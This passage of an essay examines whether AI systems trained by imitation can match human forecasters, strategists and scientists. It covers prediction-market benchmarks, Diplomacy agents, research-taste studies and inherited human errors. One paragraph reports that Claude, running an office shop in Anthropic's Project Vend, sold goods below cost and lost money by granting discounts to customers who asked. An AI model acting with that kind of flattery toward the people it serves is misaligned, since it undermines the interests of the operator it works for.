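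Good Judgment takes the copying as evidence that the systems lack judgment, and cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that its own forecasters put the probability of a cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because if the market was at 92%, going to 100% improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, and would have worsened it by 0.15 if the cut had not come.

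Using a price is also sensible, since it summarises what many traders know. It is harder to establish whether a model adds anything to the price, which it can do even if its own forecasts are worse than the market's. Suppose a market gives 60% on every question in a batch, but half of the events really have a 70% chance and the other half 50%. A model detects the difference but exaggerates it, forecasting 90% and 30%. The market's expected Brier score is 0.24 and the model's is 0.27. But a forecaster who starts from the market price and moves a third of the way toward the model's forecast will give 70% and 50%, for an expected score of 0.23.

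In general, if g is the market's forecast, f the model's and y the outcome, the combined forecast is g + λ(f − g). The best value of λ is

λ* = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

and it improves the score by E[(f − g)(g − y)]² / E[(f − g)²]. What matters is whether the model tends to be above the market when the market is too low, and below it when the market is too high.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four open models on 4,974 resolved questions. They gave the models no search tools or prices, and compared their forecasts with those from markets, crowds or statistical methods. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of these outside forecasts, but combining the models' forecasts with the outside ones improved the score by 3.35%. The models improved the forecasts more where markets were thin or crowds were small. When the models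 saw the outside forecast first, the improvement they could offer fell by about half, so giving a model the price seems to make it less useful to someone who already has the price.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a self-published analysis of 25 ForecastBench rounds, is more pessimistic. It found that models added almost no information beyond the prices in liquid markets, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but that comparison covers only one round. Both findings could be right, because a heavily traded market leaves less for any forecaster to add.

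### How much comes from imitation

GPT-4.5's closeness to the superforecasters on ForecastBench is poor evidence that imitation alone had taught it to forecast. OpenAI did train it by text prediction, fine-tuning and RLHF, without the long runs of RLVR that produced its reasoning models. But half of its score came from market questions, where it mostly repeated prices. On dataset questions, the best language model at the time was o3, which had that reasoning training.

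ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the price. By Dominus's calculation, their typical score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without, barely better than always guessing 50%. The models in Tiwari and colleagues' study did much better than ForecastBench's when neither had prices. One had a Brier score of about 0.095, though it was the best of four models and answered a different mix of questions. Tiwari and colleagues also asked about events that were already over. They chose questions dated at least 31 days after each model's training data ended, but they could not rule out that some outcomes had leaked into that data.

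A model without search tools also lacks recent news. An analyst who had read everything up to last year would do badly at predicting whether a particular minister will resign this month. In the spring contest, Metaculus gave 65 bots summaries of recent news and nearly identical instructions, so their scores mostly reflect the underlying models. A bot based on GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, came seventh, ahead of several reasoning models, though someone had optimised its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 points with extended reasoning and 6.2 without it, and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 at a high reasoning setting and 6.5 at its ordinary one. These gaps are within the margin of error. The results suggest that extra reasoning helps somewhat, but that a model built mostly by imitation can already make fairly good use of the news.

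The remaining gains come from the software around the model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, removes outdated or irrelevant material and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning. Metaculus's simple bots finished in the top ten of every earlier contest, but none did in spring 2026. Adding forecasters helps only up to a point. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the ten best scored −0.26. The larger team probably did worse because most of the additional bots were weaker.

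Some developers also train models on questions that have already resolved. This is a form of RLVR that uses the outcome to check the model's forecast, and it gives the model something close to a human forecaster's experience. It works best for questions that resolve quickly and in large numbers.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks human judgment matters less to forecasting than he once believed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that people rely on a feel for how things tend to go because proper research would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board. On this view, AI systems have caught up with human forecasters partly by not relying on the tacit judgment that text conveys badly.

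AI forecasting systems still depend heavily on other people's work. Imitation gives a model its general knowledge of how governments and markets behave, and the forecasters' habit of starting from how often similar events have happened. At the time of the forecast, journalists supply the facts, and traders may supply a probability. An AI system could therefore match the best forecasters on a question about a war only because other people are studying that war.

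Parity also has more than one possible explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think people are already close to the limit set by chance. If so, AI systems would level off near the best humans no matter how they learned. If AI forecasters become much better than people, as Metaculus's trend would suggest, it will be hard to argue that forecasting skill tops out at the human level.

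### Conditional, causal and distant questions

People who make decisions usually want to know what will happen if they choose one option rather than another. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome, assuming another event happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark is in preparation.

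Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all disputes between two countries are severe and half are mild. Governments impose sanctions in 80% of severe disputes and 20% of mild ones. War follows 30% of severe disputes and 5% of mild ones, whether or not there are sanctions. The probability of war is then 25% after sanctions and 10% without them. Both numbers are correct, but a minister who concluded that sanctions cause wars would be wrong, because sanctions have no effect in this example.

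Prediction markets have trouble with the causal question because only one of the two choices ever happens, so nobody can pay out on the other. An AI system could make separate forecasts for severe and mild disputes, and would find that sanctions made no difference in either. Alexander's experts suggest doing this with many circumstances at once. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Forecasting them all would exhaust a human but take an AI system relatively little effort. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method can correct only for circumstances that someone thought to include.

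The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to compare what happens with and without the change, which they can't do with real history. The test assumes that AI systems' accuracy drops about as much from ordinary to causal questions in the game as it does in the real world.

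The evidence is already better for one class of causal question, since the newest models in Vivalt's study forecast the results of randomised trials fairly well. But nobody has run a randomised trial on alliances, so those forecasts are little evidence of skill in foreign policy.

Distant questions are harder to score for a simpler reason. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. FutureSearch's system said 7% and Preseen's said 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on the wording. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same medical literature. He also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. The systems said 1% and 2.2%, and he was not persuaded, because he doubted that their record covered such unusual events. (Forecasters of both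 kinds have also repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress.)

Even when the answers arrive, it takes many of them to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. Suppose each event in a set has a 7% chance, and one forecaster says 7% while another says 14%. On average, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.07², or 0.0049. But the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so it takes roughly 210 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. A website can resolve that many short-term questions in a season. Forecasts about 2040 can't be scored until 2040, and both forecasters will have changed a great deal by then.

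Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* mentions another unscored task, choosing what to forecast. In the company's trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the political context that would make an answer useful. The company gives no figures and has a commercial reason to stress what machines cannot do, but even an accurate forecast is of little use to a government if it is about the wrong event.

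### Strategy with real outcomes

A strategist has to think of options, choose one and carry it out while other people respond. The most striking reports of AI success at strategy come from financial markets. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them. But founders whose systems lost everything have less reason to report their results at conferences, and trading gives unusually fast feedback. Speed was also part of the advantage, since an AI system can search hundreds of small markets for mispriced bets. The first founder said he could not repeat the result because his system had already made the easy profits.

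Evidence from ordinary business is slower to arrive and less favourable. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Kenya, where small-business owners could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for advice. The trial measured sales and profits rather than how good the advice sounded, and found that access to the assistant had no effect on average performance. Owners who had been doing well did better with it, while those who had been doing badly did worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems. The model was an early one, so the result may not hold for current systems.

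In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, an experiment it called Project Vend. Claude found suppliers and set prices, but it gave discounts to customers who asked for them, sold some goods below cost and lost money. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made Claude too obliging. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. A shopkeeper sees the accounts every week, so people could find and correct these mistakes.

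### Diplomacy and the expectations of other players

Strategy would still be difficult in some ways with faster feedback, because the right move often depends on what other people expect, and several sets of expectations can work equally well. For example, driving on either side of the road works if everyone uses the same side. A program that learned to drive only among copies of itself could settle on one side without ever crashing, then cause an accident among people who drive on the other.

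Researchers ran into this problem with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players move simultaneously, and a player rarely does well without help from others. In the version without messages, players must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without human games. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player variant. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that is optimal against itself is also safe against any other opponent, which is why self-play worked so well for AlphaZero in chess. The full game has seven players, and there is no such guarantee. There, DORA played well among copies of itself but poorly among agents that had started from human games, and those agents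 played poorly among copies of DORA. The researchers concluded that the game has more than one stable way to play, and that self-play had found one incompatible with the human one.

Many of the same researchers then built agents that looked for stronger moves, with a penalty for straying far from what people would do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Two of these agents had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. Later in 2022, Meta's agent Cicero combined a similar method with a language model so that it could negotiate. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once.

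The winning agents used search and reinforcement learning to improve on human play, but stayed close enough to it for others to cooperate with them. This complicates the idea of convergent competence. DORA had as much feedback as its designers could give it, all of it accurate, but that feedback came only from games against itself, and DORA learned a way of playing that failed with other players.

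A public ultimatum works only if other governments take it as one, which depends on how governments have used such language in the past. A model trained on generations of dispatches and memoirs can learn what an ultimatum commits a government to, even if it doesn't reliably learn whether issuing one was wise.

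## Scientific taste: learning which ideas are worth pursuing

Scientists have to choose what to work on before they know how it will turn out. A biologist who builds a career on one protein finds out within weeks whether an experiment worked, but may need twenty years to find out whether the protein mattered. Scientific taste is the ability to judge in advance which problems, ideas and methods are worth pursuing. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure it in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to pursue, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it.

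Researchers have measured taste by whether peers approve of an idea, whether other papers cite it, and whether it turns out to be true or fruitful. The purpose of taste is to find ideas that pass the third test, and *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) defines it that way, as picking the direction whose advantage appears only in later work. But most studies use approval and citations because they are much easier to collect.

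A model's good score on one measure may be a poor guide to its score on another. Suppose that the better of two papers gets more citations 70% of the time, and that a model picks the more cited paper 80% of the time. If its mistakes are random, it picks the better paper 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If all its mistakes are on pairs where citations favour the worse paper, it picks the better one 90% of the time. If they are all on pairs where citations favour the better paper, it picks the better one 50% of the time, the same as chance.

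### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and chose a paper, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers. As in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checked the answers, but here the correct answer depended on which paper researchers had cited more.

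On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so a large model had already learned nearly as much about what scientists cite. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

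To check whether the judge had only learned which laboratories are famous or which topics are popular, Tong and colleagues tested it on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so fame and broad topic are not the whole explanation. The judge also got better at predicting peer reviewers' scores, which suggests that it learned something reviewers value. But it got better at predicting online attention too, as one would expect if it had learned fashion.

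Training on citations can also penalize good taste. A judge gets no reward for preferring a paper that is ahead of its time and has few citations so far. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss influence that comes late.

They then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas to a given paper. The judge compared each proposal with others for the same paper, and proposals earned reward by winning. Nobody carried out the ideas, but three language models, voting by majority, chose the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from a judge without citation training. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on citations, and some of it may come from writing proposals that language models rate highly.

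### Predicting what peers approve

Journal editors judge papers before anyone can cite them. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on these decisions in eight fields. They reduced each published article to a pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, then asked the models which of four prestige tiers its journal belonged to. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. After training on a few thousand examples per field, the best models' accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

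Only management had a human comparison:

| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| The same experts, individual average | 36.2% |
| 11 untrained leading models, average | 31.1% |

The majority vote leaves out 31 pitches on which the experts tied. The experts were also at a disadvantage, because the models were trained on 4,479 labelled pitches, while each expert rated eight. Neither the experts nor the models had access to the methods or results, which presumably mattered a good deal to the editors who accepted the articles.

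The untrained models were better at judging pitches than this table suggests. When GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier, it was right 76.0% of the time without training on journal decisions and 84.3% with it. It seems to have learned from ordinary text roughly which ideas a field ranks above others, but not where the field draws the lines between tiers. Six of the eleven untrained models never put a pitch in the lowest tier.

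The standards for each journal tier also change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 got 46.7% of the recent pitches right, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles, and it rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional. Gong and colleagues think this is because journals have become more selective. They describe journal tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation, not a measure of merit. If a whole field is mistaken, its journals will favor work that shares the mistake. Gong and colleagues also warn that models may inherit editors' documented bias against novel work.

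Peer approval is an unreliable standard even within a field, because peers often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by a model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, they agreed with other researchers' preferences 53% of the time. Afterwards, when they were strongly confident, they agreed with researchers from a different pair 68% of the time, so persuasion within pairs cannot explain all of the rise. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal.

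Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the scores differed widely, and they estimate that researchers agree on these 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of them, and most other models did about as well as chance. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had given a considered opinion.

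*TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) avoids the problem of disagreement by learning one researcher's taste at a time. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas written by AI, and a separate model learned to predict each person's ratings. When given pairs of ideas for new requests, these models picked the one their own researcher preferred 77% and 80% of the time. A model trained on the other researcher's ratings did so 75% of the time in both cases. Models trained on ratings by AI systems scored between 46% and 67%, though they had also received a literature review as input. The two researchers' tastes were evidently much closer to each other than to the AI systems'.

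Gu and colleagues then trained small models to write ideas for each of the two researchers. One researcher preferred these ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other in 17 of 30. Coin tosses would produce 19 or more out of 30 about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the method works for people. Again, nobody carried out the ideas.

### Wrong or early

A model whose choice of research ideas differs from a community's may have poor taste, or it may have picked ideas that the community will notice later. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, looked for evidence on which is more likely. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that the same communities published between January and August 2026.

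Citation matching measures how much the proposals and papers draw on the same earlier work. For idea matching, another language model compares their type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The "human level" is the score the 2026 papers get when each is compared with the others. The AI proposals reached about 26% of this level on citation matching and 18% on idea matching.

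The proposals score roughly 2% on idea matching, but even human papers score only about 12%, because two papers rarely take the same approach. The proposals shared problems and motivations with human papers far more often than approaches or plans. Part of the gap may be unfair to the models, because people who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring. But writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

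Eleven experienced reviewers then scored 96 proposals and 96 human papers from 0 to 100 without being told which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching human paper and half did not. The proposals scored lower in both groups:

| Average gap between papers and proposals | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Overall rating | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Feasibility | 8.3 | 14.8 |
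| Expected success | 14.8 | 25.8 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The gap in expected success supports this, but the overall ratings do not, since both groups trailed by the same amount. The reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were written by AI, compared with 39% of the papers, so they often knew what they were scoring. Their scores are another form of peer approval. Reviewers from the same community would probably underrate an idea ahead of its time, so only carrying out the unmatched proposals could settle the question.

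How often a model matched human ideas was not a good guide to the quality of its proposals, either. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and was rated 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. These ratings are based on only 16 proposals per model.

People also disagree with one another about which ideas to pursue. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, described 19 machine-learning projects to eight models and asked them to choose each project's next step from two options, one recommended by the project's authors and a plausible alternative taken from a similar paper. Depending on the model, they consistently chose the recommended step in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 comparisons and consistently chose the alternative in 15.0% to 36.2%. In a small pilot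 with ten people, 61% of answers favoured the recommended step, so people often disagreed with the projects' authors too.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experimental results are a firmer standard than opinion, and models predict the results of economists' trials fairly well. In natural science, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test. It paired abstracts from a neuroscience journal with versions with altered results. Models gave the real abstract the higher probability 81.4% of the time, while 171 neuroscientists identified it 63.4% of the time. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, so the skill seems to come from pretraining.

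It is less clear that the skill is foresight. Scientists write the opening of an abstract after they know the results, so it may contain hints about them. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered passage, so they were using the rest of the abstract. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at the test, which suggests that a good score doesn't require reasoning like a scientist's.

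A more recent test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), removes most of the hints. Experts wrote questions about 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, describing only the set-up and what the scientists measured. Models from 2025 and earlier answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. This matters for taste because a scientist with a limited budget wants to skip experiments whose results are foreseeable. Experts can identify those experiments better than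 the models can, even though their average scores are similar.

Machine learning experiments give results faster and more cheaply. In 2025, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* reported that leading models did no better than chance at picking which of two research ideas had worked better. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training on most of them, a model with only 8 billion parameters picked the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

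A version trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored lower, at 71.4%. Gong and colleagues found a larger difference. Their model that reasoned about management pitches got 40.3% right, well below the models that had simply learned the verdicts. Perhaps some of the knowledge needed to judge ideas well is hard to put into words.

Leaderboards mostly list ideas that someone thought worth publishing. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) instead had models propose 288 changes to working programs and ran them all. Five models then predicted each change's effect. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the results (R² = 0.49). More reasoning helped here, since Opus 5.5's R² was 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting.

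Under a simple statistical model, someone who follows a forecaster's top choice gets on average a fraction √R² of the gain that the best idea offers, or 70% for Opus 5.5. That would save much computing time. But the researchers had asked that half of the changes make the program worse, and some of these may have been easy to recognise, so choosing among changes that all look promising is probably harder.

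In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers, proposed follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate system attempted all 415 experiments, and other models then judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The proposing models' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that ranking worked better than taking the first experiment each model wrote.

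### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Models look much stronger when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight machine-learning problems and limited each attempt to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model under test proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the score, and the model decided what to try next. At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent, and the best of their attempts served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

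This is good evidence of tactical taste, at least where scores come back quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', who had seen the scores. With only four problems, that could be chance. But it may help explain why models did so badly in IdeaTaste, where they had to settle on an approach without trying anything. (The models in IdeaTaste were also weaker.)

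Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI systems' final submissions against the literature. None contained an entirely new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts had combined known methods, and 8% of their submissions changed one of those methods, so the tasks may not have required invention.

The AI proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 also required tactical taste, because most of the intermediate results one could try on the way to a long proof lead nowhere. But people had chosen the problems. Mathematicians knew the conjectures were worth proving because they had worked out, often over generations, what would follow from them. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can solve such problems, but only weak evidence that it could have picked them out from the many questions nobody asks. A proof checker can't help with that choice,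 because it accepts any correct proof, whether or not the theorem matters.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, and feedback on that choice is slow. If an AI system posed an important new conjecture today, mathematicians might need decades to recognise its importance. AI may shorten the wait, since a system that can prove hard theorems can also explore what a new conjecture would imply, but people would still have to decide which implications they cared about.

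## Which human errors carry over

A model that learns from human text loses some of the writers' mistakes, keeps others and repeats a few more often than the writers did. What happens to a mistake depends mainly on how many texts contain it and how many contradict it:

| Kind of error | Example | What imitation does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | A historian misdates a treaty | Removes it if enough other writers give the right date |
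| Error that some sources correct | Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | Keeps or removes it, depending on whose writing the model continues |
| Error of selection | Journals publish trials that worked and reject those that failed | Keeps it, however much text there is |
| Consensus error | Until the 1980s, nearly all doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid | Keeps it, and may repeat it more consistently than people did |

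Whether a model inherits a human mistake can depend on when its training text was written. In the 1980s, researchers showed that a bacterium causes many ulcers, so the correction appears many times in the text used to train a model today. If a model had been trained on the medical journals of 1975, almost nothing in its training text would have contradicted the old view.

### Slips and popular falsehoods

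Low-temperature sampling favors the most common version of a claim, so it filters out individual writers' slips as it did chess blunders, but only when several writers cover the same point. If only one memoir describes a private dinner and it gives the wrong year, the training text contains no other accounts to offset the error.

When a false belief is popular, the most common answer in human text may be wrong. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models are better at predicting what people write, and people often answer such questions with the misconception.

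That result mostly no longer holds. The training text already contained the correct answers, in encyclopedias and medical handbooks, and post-training makes a model's answers more like a handbook and less like casual conversation. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested four instruction-tuned models on medical claims that lack evidence. 85% of their answers denied the claims and 10% supported them. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models probably do better.

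The remaining mistakes reflected the training text. Models tended to support a false claim more often when a larger share of the documents on the subject promoted it, and this share predicted their support better than the number of such documents did. This is to be expected from the pretraining loss. If 900 of 1,000 documents support a claim, the best predictor gives it a probability of 0.9. If 9,000 of 100,000 do, the probability is only 0.09, although ten times as many documents support it.

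Post-training can remove a falsehood only if somebody involved knows that it is false. In 1975, the people who write example answers and rate the model's answers would have approved of the theory that stress causes ulcers.

### Corrections that few texts repeat

Even a published correction may have little effect on a model if it is rare in the text. When a journal retracts a paper, it prints a short notice, but the articles that cited the paper as sound usually stay unchanged. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82%, 84% and 88% of cases, the three models wrongly said that the article had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it, sometimes in detail.

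The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Given the full text of 34,070 unretracted articles, they produced only 55 false claims of retraction, and these did not seem to come from flaws in the articles. The models evidently treat almost everything in print as valid.

A model that can search the web could find a retraction in seconds, but only if it checks for one. In an example from *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct doesn't check and confidently gives an answer that later corrections had overturned.

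### Results that never reached print

Selection errors are harder to remove because the text that would correct them does not exist. Suppose that a teaching method raises exam scores by 1 point, and that each trial estimates this benefit with a standard error of 1 point. If journals publish only the trials with a statistically significant benefit (an estimate above 1.96 points), about 17% of trials are published, and their average estimate is about 2.5 points. A model that learned this literature perfectly would overstate the benefit by a factor of about 2.5, and more trials filtered in the same way would not help. GPT-4 exaggerated the effects of survey experiments by a factor of about two, and inflated results in its training text may be one reason.

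Published results still contain some evidence of the missing trials. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, and a finding usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A lucky result from a weak effect will usually pass this threshold only narrowly, so significant findings that barely pass deserve less trust. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) introduces a way to calculate, from the p-value, how likely a published finding is to replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study would give a significant result in the same direction.

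The calculation works despite publication bias because the bias changes how many findings appear at each p-value, but not the mix of true effects among published findings with the same p-value. It therefore doesn't require knowing how many failed trials went unpublished. The method's forecasts of actual replications had a lower average squared error than those of prediction markets where people bet on the outcomes.

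Replication is a good test of whether a model can do more than repeat published findings, since the original papers all report success. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the original effects appeared. Other researchers had already repeated the studies, and nine had replicated. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant cases a method finds with the share of its picks that are right, ranged from 55% to 77%.

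These scores are poor if the goal is to find the successful replications. Predicting that all 14 studies would replicate would find all nine successes and be right on 9 of 14 picks, for an F1 of 78%. The sample is also tiny, and the models are old. Low temperatures remove random slips, but Saynova and colleagues also found that these settings make simulated participants too alike. This distorts the estimated effects, because the method needs the ordinary variation between people.

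Pooling several models may help. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work in which pooled model forecasts matched or approached those of human crowds. But a formula that uses only the p-value can beat a prediction market, so matching a crowd would be a modest achievement. A model would have to beat the formula to show that it had detected anything beyond the p-value, such as an implausible theory or a badly designed questionnaire.

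Even then, the model might be copying human critics. Since the early 2010s, psychologists have written a great deal about why so many of their findings failed to replicate, and a model can learn from this writing to distrust small samples and surprising effects. That skill would be useful, but the model would have learned it from people who had already noticed the error.

### Models that know only the past

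Researchers can test what a model does with an error that none of its sources correct by training it only on text from before the correction. Several groups have built such date-limited models, often called "vintage" models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces a set trained on Polish text from before 1918 and describes two larger projects. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models whose training text ends at various dates between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the approach to classical Chinese and lists other vintage models, including Talkie-1930 and GPT-1900.

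These models lack information about events after their training text ends, as their makers intended. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a test of TypewriterLM and similar models on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The researchers measured how improbable each description was under each model. The descriptions became more improbable from around the date at which a model's training text ended, and remained so for later events. The researchers also asked the models directly whether they knew of each event, and counted a correct answer about an event after that date as a sign that modern text had leaked into the training data.

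A model that fails to predict later events may still be able to anticipate discoveries. No one could have worked out from the newspapers of 1912 the date on which the First World War would begin. But astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and some had proposed an unseen planet to explain it. Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. A model trained only on text from before then would have the evidence against Newton, but a large majority of the writers in that text took his theory for granted. If the model merely predicted the next sentence, it would usually propose the planet.

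In a short post, Wu reports testing six leading models on 4,760 real breakthroughs, with strict limits on how recent the models' knowledge could be, and concludes that they recognise science but cannot forecast it. But forecasting a breakthrough is harder than noticing that an accepted belief is wrong, because the forecaster has to guess what people will find as well as where they are mistaken.

Vintage models are also a poor test of reasoning so far. They are small, and people had not written enough by 1913 to train a model as capable as current ones. If TypewriterLM failed to doubt Newton, the cause could be the opinions in its sources or poor reasoning.

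### Forecasts of AI progress

The clearest recent example of people and models making the same mistake is a forecast about AI. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. Alexander reports that in early summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving another that year.

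In September, OpenAI's agents found a proof for the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). In November, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, and the communities behind the proof assistant Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

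Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone would prove little. But earlier forecasts also put such a result much too late. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. The 17 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median of December 2035, although that question also required a peer-reviewed publication and an AI working independently.

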